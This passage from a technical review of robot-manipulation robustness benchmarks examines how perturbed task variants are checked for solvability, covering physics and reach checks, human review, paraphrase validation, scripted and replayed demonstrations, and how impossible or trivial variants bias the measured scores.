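| A collision-free path exists | Required when an obstacle restricts the path | Obstacles block the demonstrated path, with no stated check for another |
| The cameras can see the target | No minimum | No minimum |
| The task isn't already complete | Not listed | Not described |

### Six checks before the robot moves

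To check that the physics settles, the generator holds the arm still, runs the simulator for a second or two, and confirms that every object has stopped close to its intended position. This check is especially important for LIBERO-Plus, because Fei and colleagues change a target's height and tilt as well as its horizontal position, and a bottle that starts at a slant may fall over and roll away. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* avoids much of the problem by limiting pose changes to horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical axis.

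Overlapping objects are a related fault, because the simulator pushes them apart, sometimes hard enough to throw them across the table. In RoboPRO, each cluttered scene has 6 to 15 obstacles with a minimum spacing of 5 centimetres. If that is the distance between their centres, two bottles 8 centimetres wide could still overlap by 3 centimetres. Comparing the objects' full shapes is safer. The scene generator in *Sceniris* (2025) does this for many scenes at once and redraws only those that fail. Objects must also fit where they are supposed to go. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changes the size of a container's opening, the object must still fit completely inside, with some clearance.

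The third check uses inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put the robot's hand at a given position and orientation. If no such angles exist within the joint limits, the arm can't reach that pose. Because the robot must also lift the object and set it down without changing its grip, *Optimizing Robotic Placement via Grasp-Dependent Feasibility Prediction* (2025) requires a solution at every waypoint of the pick-and-place motion, not just at the grasp, and requires the joints to stay within their limits between waypoints. *MRBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robot arms, adds safety margins to the calculation and uses the simulator when the calculation is inconclusive.

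Inverse kinematics can ignore collisions, so a bowl may pass the reach check even if it is behind a row of bottles. A motion planner can look for a way around them. Any path it finds is valid for its model of the robot and scene, but a failed search doesn't prove that no path exists. In *REAP* (2026), a study of how robots rearrange objects, an action counts as infeasible when the software finds no joint angles or no collision-free path within its planning budget. The planner searches randomly, and repeating a check changes the verdict in about 1.2% of cases. At that rate, about 20 of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s 1,648 variants would change verdict on a second run, so it makes sense to repeat a failed search before rejecting a variant.

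RoboPRO's generator places obstacles in the space that the arm sweeps through during a demonstration, which ensures that they obstruct the robot's usual motion but may leave it no other way through. Li and colleagues planned collision-free demonstrations in other scenes with the same amount of clutter, which suggests that many layouts remain passable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* explicitly requires a complete route for its restricted-path variants. Most of these routes seem to exist, since LingBot-VA, one of the 17 policies in that paper, completed 78% to 100% of the episodes in each suite.

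The generator can check visibility by counting the target's pixels in the camera image and comparing that number with the count when nothing blocks the target. In one example in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an object covers 72% of the target. The same coverage of a round bowl 10 centimetres wide, one metre from LIBERO's camera, would leave about 210 of 750 pixels visible, probably enough to locate it.

How much of the scene the fixed camera must show depends on the policy's other cameras. When an object blocks the fixed camera's view throughout the episode, OpenVLA-OFT completes 42% to 98% of episodes, depending on the suite. A version without the wrist camera completes no episodes in three suites and 7% in the fourth. Some of these blocked-view variants may be solvable only with a wrist camera, so a visibility check should use the same cameras as the policy.

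The last check is to run the success checker on the settled scene before the robot receives a command. If a perturbation has moved the bowl into the goal region, every policy succeeds immediately. Leaving the arm still for the full time limit would also catch an object that slowly slides into place. Peng and colleagues handle a similar problem in their safety scores by not counting violations that existed before the robot touched anything.

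### Rejection weakens the strongest levels

When a check fails, the generator usually draws new random values. It tends to reject the largest draws, so the accepted variants are milder than expected from the published settings.

Suppose a designer shifts a bowl horizontally, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each of two directions, and rejects shifts of more than 15 centimetres because the arm can't reach that far. The share rejected is e^(−15² / (2 × 10²)), or 32%. The table applies this limit to standard deviations of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres, to match the three levels RoboCasa-Shift uses for the robot's base.

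| Standard deviation in each direction | Draws rejected | Mean shift before rejection | Mean shift after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0% | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 5 cm | 1% | 6.3 cm | 6.2 cm |
| 10 cm | 32% | 12.5 cm | 8.9 cm |

The third level is set to be twice as strong as the second, but its mean shift among the accepted episodes is 1.4 times as large. A policy's success might therefore level off at the top of the scale because the perturbation itself does.

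If the levels share one random draw per episode, as in RoboCasa-Shift, the designer can preserve the spacing by discarding the episode at every level when its strongest version fails. In this example, the mean shifts become 1.8, 4.4 and 8.9 centimetres, so the lower levels are weaker than before but the proportions between levels are right.

Rejection can also bias the direction of a change. Suppose the arm can reach only as far as a straight line 10 centimetres beyond the bowl's normal position. Rejecting every position past the line removes 16% of draws, and the remaining positions average 2.9 centimetres closer to the robot than the normal position. The benchmark then tests near positions more thoroughly than far ones.

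Designers should therefore publish the distribution of accepted changes and the rejection rate for each task and level. Neither *LIBERO-Pro2.0* nor RoboPRO gives these figures. With 40 tasks and 42 perturbations, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* could have had 1,680 variants. The final set has 1,648, so only 32 combinations are missing, but those 32 don't include any variants that the designers kept by making the change smaller.

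### Nearly 20,000 videos

After this filtering, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used six rounds of human review involving all its authors. In each round, they ran π0.5 twice on every variant, which produced about 3,296 videos per round and 19,776 in total, or more than 82 hours of footage.

The reviewers checked that each change had taken effect and that the task still made sense and was physically possible. This included checking that moved objects had sensible positions, that the robot had a feasible path, and that changes during the episode happened at the right moment. They corrected and reran invalid or ambiguous variants, and removed combinations that still failed these checks.

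This is a large effort compared with RoboCasa-Shift's audit of 156 reset records, and it should have caught most faults that are obvious on screen, such as a floating bowl or an obstacle standing on the plate. Repeating the review also helps catch errors that the corrections introduce. But the videos average only about 15 seconds, and *SafeStage* (2026), a robot safety benchmark, cautions that brief contacts and small clearance violations can be hard to see in rendered video.

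The reviewers were also checking their own work. They knew what each perturbation was meant to do, which makes side effects easier to overlook. The paper doesn't report how many faults each round found, so readers can't tell whether the sixth round still found new ones. The designers could have measured accuracy by secretly adding variants with known faults and counting how many the reviewers caught.

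A more basic limitation is that a video of a failing policy doesn't show that success was possible. With a fixed delay or another constant timing change, π0.5 completes only 0.8% of episodes on the eight test tasks, so the reviewers probably saw almost only failures. A delay is also hard to recognise on video, and the reviewers checked execution logs for timing and command faults when necessary. The logs can confirm that the delay occurred, but not that a robot could still complete the task. LingBot-VA's 86.7% success rate under the same changes is much better evidence that the variants are solvable, but it came from the later evaluation rather than the review.

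Each of the 1,648 variants has one perturbation, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports results for combinations. Five policies complete 70% to 88% of episodes when the fit between an object and its container changes, and 87% to 99% when an object changes colour. With both changes, they complete 9% to 13%. The other two combinations that include the changed fit give almost the same result.

The paper concludes that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations, but combining the changes may have made most of the tasks impossible, for example by putting the resized object in the wrong place. A new colour seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, and 12.5% is exactly what a policy would score if it always completed one of the eight test tasks and never the others. This is only an inference from the averages, and results for each task would help to test it. Either way, a combined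 variant needs its own checks, even if each change has passed separately.

### How often reviewers agree

If two people judge the same variants independently, their disagreements show how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. Neither *LIBERO-Pro2.0* nor RoboPRO reports such a comparison, but some related benchmarks do.

In simulated environments, *GroundAct* (2025) tests language-model agents rather than policies that control an arm. Its reviewers judged 1,804 scenarios on criteria including physical feasibility and the clarity of the instructions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before starting, each reviewer had to reach at least 0.75 against reference answers. They spent three to four minutes on each scenario.

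In *PROVE* (2026), which evaluates mobile robots, two annotators agreed in 95.4% of 1,000 episodes on whether the robot had succeeded, which is easier to see than whether it could have succeeded. Annotators also found faults in the simulator's success checker. Without seeing either verdict, they reviewed 8,677 episodes in which the checker disagreed with an automatic judge that examines images, and their own verdict contradicted the checker's in 8,280. These were all disputed cases, so the result doesn't give the checker's overall error rate.

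Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they may all overlook the same solution. In *RoboWits* (2026), three annotators controlled the simulated robot and solved all 60 tasks they sampled. In a questionnaire afterwards, the task generator's intended solution was rated feasible for only 55 of them. A reviewer who judged the other five tasks by their intended solutions might have rejected them, even though the robot could do them.

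### Whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning

Geometric checks can't detect a bad paraphrase. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires a reworded instruction to preserve the goal, the objects it refers to and the order of actions. The rules are sensible, but someone still has to decide whether each paraphrase follows them.

Fei and colleagues used language models to rewrite the instructions for LIBERO-Plus, and they don't describe checking that the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one of their examples, the original instruction is "push the plate to the front of the stove". One rewrite calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food" and the front of the stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A person could probably work out what this means from the scene. But the rewrite also asks the robot to move the plate "toward" the area rather than to it, so a robot that stopped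 halfway would arguably have followed the instruction. The later filtering wouldn't have removed a faulty rewrite, because it only excluded variants that were too easy.

A rewritten instruction may also be correct in one scene and wrong in another. For RoboPRO, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 50 test instructions for each of 80 tasks, and people then reviewed them. One example refers to an apple as "the red one" of two fruits. That works with a red apple and a banana, but not if the apple is green or the clutter includes a strawberry. Reviewers therefore need to see the scene as well as the instruction.

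Kim and colleagues describe a more thorough process for LIBERO-Para. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote separate rewordings of the action and the object, checked them, combined them, and checked the results again. Using one model for every step is a weakness, since it may miss its own errors. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write the paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 5 to judge them, showing the judge only the original and the new sentence. The two models come from the same company, so their errors may still overlap. Each paraphrase also needed a similarity score of at least 0.55, calculated from numerical representations of the sentences. This threshold should remove off-topic sentences but, like PRIDE, may miss a swap of "open" for "close".

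Kim and colleagues also had fifteen annotators each read 205 randomly chosen pairs of sentences and judge whether the rewording would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority approved 204 of the 205 pairs. Agreement between annotators was 0.854 on Gwet's AC1, which, unlike kappa, remains informative when nearly all the answers are yes.

Only 183 pairs passed a stricter threshold of 12 approvals out of 15. If the sample is representative, about 440 of the benchmark's 4,092 rewordings would fail this threshold. People disagreed mostly about suggestions, statements and indirect requests. LIBERO-Para includes hints such as "The stove is still off", which one person may hear as a request and another as a remark. If people disagree about whether a sentence is a request, a policy that does nothing hasn't clearly failed. Reporting success with and without the disputed sentences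 would show how much they affect the score.

Checking an instruction helps only if the policy receives that instruction. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that some modified copies of LIBERO read the instruction from a task-file field where five of the ten Goal tasks are worded differently. The clean Goal instructions printed in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also differ from LIBERO-Para's originals in five cases. For example, "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" appears as "Open the top layer of the drawer and put the bowl inside", and the cream cheese goes "on" the bowl instead of "in" it.

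Both Goal tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s test set are among these five. If the policies received the printed wording, the clean runs already contained a paraphrase, and the paraphrase test compared one rewording with another. Designers can rule this out by logging the exact text the policy receives in every episode.

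## Scripted experts, human demonstrations and replayed actions

A recording of a robot completing a perturbed task is better evidence that the task is solvable than inspecting the scene, because it shows that the arm can make the whole motion and that the success checker accepts the result. Designers get such recordings from scripts, people who steer the simulated arm, and other policies. They can also take the commands from an unperturbed run and replay them in the perturbed scene. The strength of the evidence depends on what information the controller had.

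### How a scripted expert works

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) provides 100 simulated tasks, each with a script that can demonstrate it. The task's designer puts waypoints in the scene file, each giving a position and orientation for the robot's hand, such as a point at the handle of a saucepan lid. At the start of each episode, the software moves the task to a random position. A motion planner then finds a path for the arm through the waypoints. For the saucepan task, the success checker requires that the gripper is holding the lid and that a sensor in the scene detects it.

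The script is an oracle because it takes the lid's position from the simulator and uses no images, but it can still fail. Before a new task joins the collection, a validation tool records several demonstrations and checks that path planning fails only a few times. James and colleagues therefore accept some failures as normal for the planner.

When an object moves, the script's success depends on how the designer defined the waypoints. *BulletArm* (2022), another set of manipulation tasks with scripted experts, allows waypoints at fixed positions in the workspace or at positions relative to an object. If a mug moves ten centimetres, a relative waypoint moves with it. With a fixed waypoint, the gripper closes where the mug used to be, even though the robot could easily have reached the mug's new position.

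Resizing an object requires a further correction to the waypoints. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) applies 14 perturbation factors to 20 RLBench tasks. In the box-closing task, it scales the box by a factor between 0.75 and 1.15. Suppose the waypoint for pushing the lid is 20 centimetres from the centre of the original box. It should be 15 centimetres from the centre of the smallest box and 23 from the centre of the largest. If it stayed at 20, the hand would pass 5 centimetres outside the smallest lid. Some waypoints scale automatically with the object, and Pumacay and colleagues reposition the others in proportion to their distance from the object's centre.

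Moving the waypoints can't make every variant solvable. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres can hold a ball 7 centimetres wide, but not the same ball enlarged to 1.25 times its size. The Colosseum therefore sets a separate size range for each object. The basketball's size varies from 0.75 to 1.25 times the original, the hockey stick's only from 0.95 to 1.05, and the laptop can shrink but not grow. Pumacay and colleagues also chose tasks whose waypoints would remain usable under perturbation. These choices exclude many impossible variants, but they may also exclude some that a better controller could complete.

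### Which of The Colosseum's factors have demonstrations

For each task, the released test data contains 25 demonstrations per applicable factor, according to the Colosseum dataset card. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks each factor applies to and whether it could make the script fail. The "receiving object" is the one the robot doesn't handle directly, such as the rack for a wine bottle.

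| Factor | Tasks | Could it make the script fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, camera pose | 20 each | No |
| Colour of the handled object | 20 | No |
| Extra objects | 20 | Yes, by blocking the path |
| Size of the handled object | 17 | Yes |
| Colour of the receiving object | 13 | No |
| Texture of the handled object | 10 | No |
| Size of the receiving object | 8 | Yes |
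| Texture of the receiving object | 7 | No |
| Mass | 5 | Yes |
| Friction | 4, counting tasks with results | Yes |

The evidence is weakest for mass and friction. Pumacay and colleagues count 235 test sets, which is exactly the sum of 195 combinations of task and factor for the other twelve factors, 20 clean sets, and 20 sets with all factors combined. The count therefore seems to leave out mass and friction, which are also missing from the list of factors in the Colosseum documentation. But the generation script supports both, and the paper reports policy results for them, so the demonstrations probably exist.

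Each test set also has 25 episodes, and Pumacay and colleagues generated the test data once for all policies, so every test episode probably starts from a state that the script has solved. PerAct, one of the policies they tested, completed no clean episodes on six of the 20 tasks, including emptying a dishwasher and wiping a desk. Without the demonstrations, a reader might suspect that these tasks were broken.

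For nine of the 14 factors, however, a perturbed demonstration is little better evidence of solvability than a clean one, because the script doesn't use the images. The light factor is the clearest example. It draws the red, green and blue intensity of all three lights from 0 to 0.5. If all three values were close to zero and the simulator added no other light, the images would be almost black, but the script would still succeed as usual.

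When the planner fails, the software tries again. In an example in Colosseum's *Quickstart*, the planner fails to close a red box and the software moves on to another episode. The failure is probably due to the box's position or bad luck in the planner's random search. It can't be due to the colour, which the planner doesn't use. The collection script sets the maximum number of attempts to 20, but the guide doesn't explain what happens after the last one.

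If failed attempts are retried, a script can produce a complete set of demonstrations even when it fails on most starting states. Suppose it can solve only 20% of a variant's starting states and gets 20 attempts at each demonstration. It would have a 98.8% chance of producing any given demonstration and about a 75% chance of producing a full set of 25. Designers could make the failure rate visible by publishing the number of attempts.

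RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, keeps a test scene only if its scripted expert completes the task there. In principle, this gives the same guarantee as The Colosseum's demonstrations, that a controller with privileged information has succeeded once from each starting state. The filter also has the same bias, because it discards both impossible scenes and scenes that are merely difficult for the script, such as those where clutter leaves only a narrow path.

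Both methods also inherit any faults in the success checker, such as those that Song and colleagues found.

### What one success or sixty failures prove

If a scripted expert completes a variant once, the variant is solvable from that starting state, with the information the expert had and in the time it took. It may not be solvable in another episode where the bowl starts five centimetres further left. James and colleagues' demonstrations last from about 100 to 1,000 steps, depending on the task, and a 400-step demonstration doesn't show that a policy could finish within 300.

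A failure is harder to interpret. The planner may have run out of search time, a waypoint may be in the wrong place, or the object may have slipped. More attempts help, but they never reduce the possible success rate to zero. If a controller's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

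p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 60 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 4.9%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. With 25 attempts, the size of one of The Colosseum's test sets, the limit is 11%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. If a deterministic controller makes 60 attempts from the same starting state, they count as only one.

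Most of the zeros in the results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* appear to be zero successes in 60 episodes, 30 for each of two tasks. For either task alone, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the controller that made the attempts. In one of that benchmark's perturbations, an object blocks the destination shortly before the robot puts something down there. On the Object suite, 16 of the 17 policies completed no episodes, while LingBot-VA completed every episode. A reader who saw only the other 16 results might have concluded that the variants were impossible. The difference could also mean that the perturbation worked differently in LingBot-VA's runs, and the episode recordings would show whether it did.

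### People at the controls

Teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm, can solve variants that a script cannot, because a person can recover from a slipped grasp or find a way around an obstacle without waypoints.

For LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues recorded 2,520 human demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, or about four per task. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset and steered the simulated arm while the software stored the arm's state and commands 20 times per second. The researchers later replayed the commands in the simulator to record the camera images. They kept only successful, smooth runs without noticeable pauses or roundabout paths.

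These demonstrations show that the training tasks are solvable, but they don't cover the harder test scenes, in which objects swap places or change size. The time limit in the test is 1.1 times the average human completion time. Wang and colleagues tried other limits and found that success rose most between 1.0 and 1.1 times the human average and levelled off beyond 1.3.

That limit is tight even for people. If successful human times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean, about one in four successful human runs would exceed it. Since the researchers removed slow runs before using the data, an ordinary operator might exceed it more often. A person may therefore be able to solve a variant, but not within the benchmark's time limit.

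Human operators also usually have better information than the policy. A headset lets them see depth and look at the scene from another side. If the perturbation blurs the policy's images but the operator sees the scene sharply, the operator's success, like a script's, shows only that the robot can make the motion.

Pumacay and colleagues had operators choose positions for a real robot's hand from a live three-dimensional image taken by the robot's depth camera, and a motion planner moved the arm there. This ties the operator's choices more closely to what the camera records, although an operator standing beside the robot can also look at the table. The 20 demonstrations, five for each of four tasks, were training data without perturbations.

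In a stronger test, the person would see only what the policy receives: the perturbed images at their original resolution, the instruction, and the readings of the arm's position. The person's commands would also be subject to the same delays and movement limits as the policy's. The simulator could wait for the person between steps, so slow reactions wouldn't use up the time limit. If the person succeeds repeatedly from varied starting states, the information is sufficient, at least for someone with general human knowledge of objects.

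The operators would first need to attempt the clean task under the same restrictions. Suppose they complete 19 of 20 perturbed episodes with a full view of the scene, but only 4 of 20 with the policy's images. If they also complete 19 of 20 clean episodes with the policy's images, the perturbation has probably removed information they needed. If they complete only 4 of 20 clean episodes with those images, the controls or the small images are the problem, and the test can't show whether the perturbation removed needed information. Each operator should also see each starting state only once, because someone who remembers where the bowl was doesn't need the image to find it.

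### The 39,390 trajectories in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* comes with 30 recorded trajectories for each of its 1,313 training variants, 39,390 in total. They come from π0.5, human demonstrators, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, run through the company's coding agent Codex.

A success by π0.5 shows that a policy can complete the variant using only its ordinary inputs. A success by another source might not show this, because a program written by GPT-5.6 Sol might read object positions from the simulator, and a person might have a better view than the policy's cameras provide. The paper doesn't describe what information the programs and people had, or how many trajectories came from each source. For some variants, π0.5 is unlikely to have supplied many. At its 0.8% success rate under constant timing changes, it would need about 3,750 attempts to produce 30 successes.

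The paper also doesn't state that every trajectory ends in success, and a trajectory is evidence of solvability only if the checker accepted it. Most of them probably do succeed, since they are meant for training policies, but training data sometimes includes failures. *HDFlow* (2026), which introduces a method for planning long tasks, uses RLBench's scripted experts to generate both successes and failures, producing the failures by disturbing the expert's motion or stopping it early.

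The paper reports no such trajectories for the 335 evaluation variants, which determine the scores. The training variants can't fully substitute for them. Both sets use the same kinds of perturbation, but the designers chose the affected objects, distances and directions separately for each task, so a clear path around an obstacle in one scene doesn't guarantee a clear path in another. During the six rounds of review, the designers ran π0.5 twelve times on each evaluation variant, but they don't report how many of these runs succeeded.

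The published policy scores fill most of this gap. Each score for a suite and perturbation is an average over two tasks, so any policy that scores above 50% must have completed both tasks at least once. In the Goal suite, for example, eight policies score exactly 50% when an object blocks the destination, which could mean that they always complete one task and never the other. LingBot-VA scores 93.3% under the same perturbation, so both tasks can be completed.

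At least one policy scores above 50% in 161 of the 167 combinations of suite and perturbation that have results. These 161 combinations contain 321 of the 335 evaluation variants, so some policy has completed each of those variants at least once without privileged information. For another 12 variants, including the Goal and Long variants in which the target moves while the robot is reaching for it, the average scores are too low to confirm a success on both tasks. The remaining two variants, in which objects swap places in the Spatial suite, have no published results.

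The policies' successes are better evidence of solvability than a script's would be, because the policies had to rely on their own inputs. But they don't show how many of a variant's starting states are solvable. A policy that scores 60% may be failing in the other 40% because those states are unsolvable or because the policy isn't good enough.

### Replaying a clean run

Designers can also record the commands from a clean run and send them to the robot again in the perturbed scene, without using the new images or instruction. Because each command is a small movement relative to the hand's current position, the hand follows almost the same path as before. If the replay succeeds, the old motion still works, and if it fails, the variant probably requires new behaviour.

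*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a replay test for five policies and the 20 perturbations that occur during an episode. After the perturbation, the software replays the actions from an unperturbed reference run. The table compares these replays with π0.5's ordinary performance under the same perturbations.

| Change during the episode | π0.5 acting normally | Replay of π0.5's reference run |
|---|---|---|
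| The instruction gets new wording | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| Something temporarily hides the target | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| Irrelevant objects move | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| The camera moves | 16.3% | 98.8% |
| An obstacle appears on the path | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| The destination moves | 76.9% | 7.5% |
| The gripper fails to close on its first attempt | 87.6% | 1.9% |
| The target moves | 50.4% | 0.0% |

When something temporarily hides the target, replay succeeds in about 99% of episodes for three of the five policies (π0.5, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy). When the target moves, replay succeeds in 0% to 2% of episodes for all five. For the same three policies, replay also succeeds in at least 92% of episodes under eight other changes, including changed lighting and lost camera images. Under the remaining ten, which include repeated commands and a dropped object, it succeeds in at most 22% of episodes.

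Replay can therefore show whether a perturbation has its intended effect. If a designer moves a bowl by one centimetre and the gripper can tolerate an error of that size, the replay will succeed, so a policy could pass the variant without detecting that the bowl had moved. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, replay still succeeds in 17% of π0.5's obstacle episodes. The obstacle probably didn't block the old route in those episodes, so they don't test whether a policy can find a new one.

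Replay tests need a control, which designers can provide by replaying every reference run in the unperturbed scene. OpenVLA-OFT's replays succeed in only 48.8% of episodes when just the instruction changes. A replay doesn't use the instruction, so the reference runs must fail to reproduce about half the time even without a change to the scene, perhaps because some of them were failures or because the replay starts from a slightly different state. This makes 48.8% the ceiling for this policy's replays. They also succeed in 48.8% of episodes when something hides the target, so the low rate there doesn't show that the policy's motion is more sensitive to that change.

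High replay success does not show that the policy's inputs are sufficient to solve the perturbed task. The replayed commands already reflect what the policy saw in clear images during the unperturbed run, including where the target was, so the replay would succeed just as often with every camera blacked out.

In the table's camera test, the arm could have completed nearly every episode by repeating its old motion, so π0.5's low score comes from how it responds to the moved camera and not from the robot's reach or the time limit. Replay can't show whether the new view contained enough information to do the task. Cosmos Policy's normal runs are better evidence of that, since it completes 75.8% of episodes under the same change using its own observations.

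The same limitation applies to some training data. According to Wang and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus created its training set by rendering new images for the states and actions in LIBERO's original demonstrations. A successful run in that set shows that the recorded motion works in the altered scene, but not that a person or a policy could have chosen it from the altered images.

A variant can be solvable even when replay success is low. After the target moves, π0.5 completes half of the episodes in the normal way, although replaying its old motion never works. After the failed first grasp, it completes 87.6%, mostly by doing something that wasn't in the reference run.

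When the policies in the same experiment pause after the change and then continue, four of the five complete 86% to 99% of episodes under each of the 20 perturbations. The pause raises Cosmos Policy's success rate after the target moves from 21.7% to 98.1%. A pause gives a policy time to receive new images, but it would be surprising if that alone made a moved target as easy as a reworded instruction. The disturbance may have ended during the pause, or the pause may have prevented it from starting. Until the recordings rule out both possibilities, these successes can't count as evidence that the perturbed variants are solvable.

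## How impossible and trivial variants change the measured score

Checks and demonstrations reduce the number of impossible and trivial variants in a benchmark, but some usually remain. Their effect on the score can be large enough to change which policy looks more robust, and it is easy to calculate if their shares are known.

### The score as a weighted average

Let u be the share of variants that are impossible and t the share that are trivial. Let c be the policy's success rate on the clean tasks, and h its success rate on the remaining variants, which are solvable but harder than the clean tasks. Impossible variants contribute no successes, and trivial ones contribute successes at the clean rate. The measured success rate S is therefore:

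S = (1 − u − t)h + tc

The designer wants to know h. Subtracting S from c gives the drop that the benchmark reports:

c − S = (1 − u − t)(c − h) + uc

Faulty variants dilute the real drop, c − h. The impossible ones also add a penalty, uc, to every policy's measured drop, however robust the policy is.

Some LIBERO-PRO variants are trivial. One perturbation moves tasks to a living-room table, but *RageVLA* (2026) points out that five of the ten tasks in the Long suite already take place there, so they stay unchanged. For that suite, t is 0.5. A policy that completes 90% of the clean episodes and none of the moved tasks would still score 45%. If the policy's clean success is similar on both halves of the suite, a reader can calculate its success on the moved tasks as h = 2S − c.

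The same perturbation has also produced impossible variants. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs. One bug made LIBERO-PRO load object positions saved for a different room, so the objects started in mid-air, fell and bounced off the table.

In the formula, u and t are fixed for the benchmark, but they can differ between policies. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that does not use the instruction and looks up each task by its number. It completes 98.8% of clean episodes in LIBERO's Goal suite. For this model, every reworded instruction would be a trivial variant as long as the task number stayed the same.

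### Smaller gaps and steeper slopes

Suppose 15% of a benchmark's variants are impossible and 30% are trivial. Two policies each complete 95% of the clean tasks, but one solves 60% of the remaining variants and the other 40%. Their scores are:

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 61.5%

0.55 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 50.5%

The stronger policy's score is 1.5 points above the true 60%, so a designer who tested the benchmark on that policy alone would notice nothing wrong. The weaker policy's score is 10.5 points too high, so the measured gap between the two policies is 11 points instead of 20.

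With these shares, the errors cancel for a policy that solves 63% of the remaining variants. Policies below that level score too high and policies above it score too low, so one that solves 90% would score 78%. Almost half of the episodes are also spent on impossible or trivial variants, so estimating h with the same precision takes about 1.8 times as many episodes.

Impossible variants can also make the score fall as severity rises. Suppose a policy solves 80% of the solvable variants at each of three severity levels, and there are no trivial variants. If 0%, 10% and 30% of the variants are impossible at the three levels, the policy scores 80%, 72% and 56%. It seems to become less robust, although only the share of impossible variants changes.

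Trivial variants at the mildest level make the decline in scores steeper. If 30% of the level 1 variants are trivial and the policy's clean success rate is 95%, its level 1 score rises from 80% to 84.5%. In practice, a benchmark is quite likely to have trivial variants at mild levels and impossible ones at severe levels, because small changes are the most likely to have no effect and large ones the most likely to break the task. Designers who worry about severity reversals should therefore be almost as careful with a smooth decline.

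### Drops and ratios

Comparing policies by their drop in success rate can be misleading when their clean success rates differ. In this example, 30% of the variants are impossible and none are trivial.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 95% | 75% |
| Success on solvable variants | 80% | 58% |
| True drop | 15 points | 17 points |
| Measured success | 56% | 41% |
| Measured drop | 39 points | 34 points |

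Policy A is slightly more robust, but it looks less robust because the penalty uc grows with the clean success rate. The impossible variants take 28.5 points from A and 22.5 from B. In this example, the order reverses once impossible variants make up just over 9% of all variants.

Dividing by the clean success rate avoids the reversal. The share of clean performance that a policy retains is:

S / c = (1 − u − t)(h / c) + t

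If u and t are the same for both policies, the policy with the higher true ratio h / c always has the higher measured ratio. Policy A truly retains 84% of its clean performance and policy B 77%. Including the impossible variants lowers these figures to 59% and 54%, but A still ranks above B.

Whether robustness is measured as a drop in score or as a ratio to the clean score can change how policies rank in published results. Under the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* sets before the episode, π0 has the smallest drop of all 17 policies, from 63.8% to 38.6%, mostly because its clean score was low. It retains only about 60% of its clean score, which ranks it around thirteenth. MolmoAct2 loses slightly more points but retains 73%, the highest share.

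### When the policy already fails the clean task

Ratios become unreliable when clean success is very low, because a few lucky episodes can double or halve them. Drops are no better, because a policy that completes 5% of clean episodes can lose at most 5 percentage points, even if the perturbation makes it fail every time.

In RoboCasa-Shift, GR00T N1.5 failed 80 episodes under the strongest blur. It had also failed 21 of these episodes without blur, so only the other 59 failures could be evidence that blur harmed its performance.

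To limit this problem, Wang and colleagues required at least 12 successes in 20 clean episodes, and four of the 16 candidate tasks qualified. They first ran each candidate for ten episodes and dropped those with three or fewer successes. Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0, had 1 and 2 successes, respectively, in 40 clean episodes on the four chosen tasks, and they were not tested under perturbation. On a wider set of 24 tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 2 of 240 episodes.

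Leaving out those two policies was clearly right, since a perturbation could have lowered SmolVLA's score by at most 2.5 points. The case for excluding 12 of the 16 tasks is weaker. Three of the four remaining tasks involve a sink, while the excluded ones include loading a dishwasher and preparing coffee. The results describe one policy on tasks it performs fairly well, and perturbations may disrupt half-learned skills more easily.

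Chance also affects which tasks pass the gate. Steaming food in the microwave missed it by one success, with 11 out of 20. Rinsing the sink passed with 14, succeeding in all of the first ten episodes but four of the next ten. The 95% confidence interval for 11 successes runs from 34% to 74%, so 20 episodes are too few to reliably separate these two tasks.

Selecting tasks this way can also inflate the clean success rate. The four tasks had 15, 14, 16 and 14 successes during screening. These add up to 59, the number of clean successes in the main experiment, so the same results seem to have been used for both. A task with a true success rate of 50% that passes screening would average 64% in its 20 screening episodes. Part of any later drop would then be a return to the true rate. The effect is probably small here, because the mildest camera turn caused no net loss. Running new clean episodes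 after screening would remove it.

A lower threshold would have kept more of the useful data. Six tasks passed the check after the first ten episodes but missed the final threshold. Together they had 56 clean successes in 120 episodes, nearly as many as the four tasks that met it. Including them would have almost doubled the number of successes that a perturbation could turn into failures, but would have required 1,440 more perturbed episodes. For a benchmark meant to represent household work, the lower threshold seems a better compromise, provided the results for each task are published. The strict threshold suits a narrower study of how and when a competent policy starts to fail.

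### Successes that should not count

The formula assumes that impossible variants score zero. If the success checker wrongly accepts a share f of the episodes on these variants, S rises by uf. False successes can also occur on solvable variants, which raises h, and on clean tasks, which raises c.

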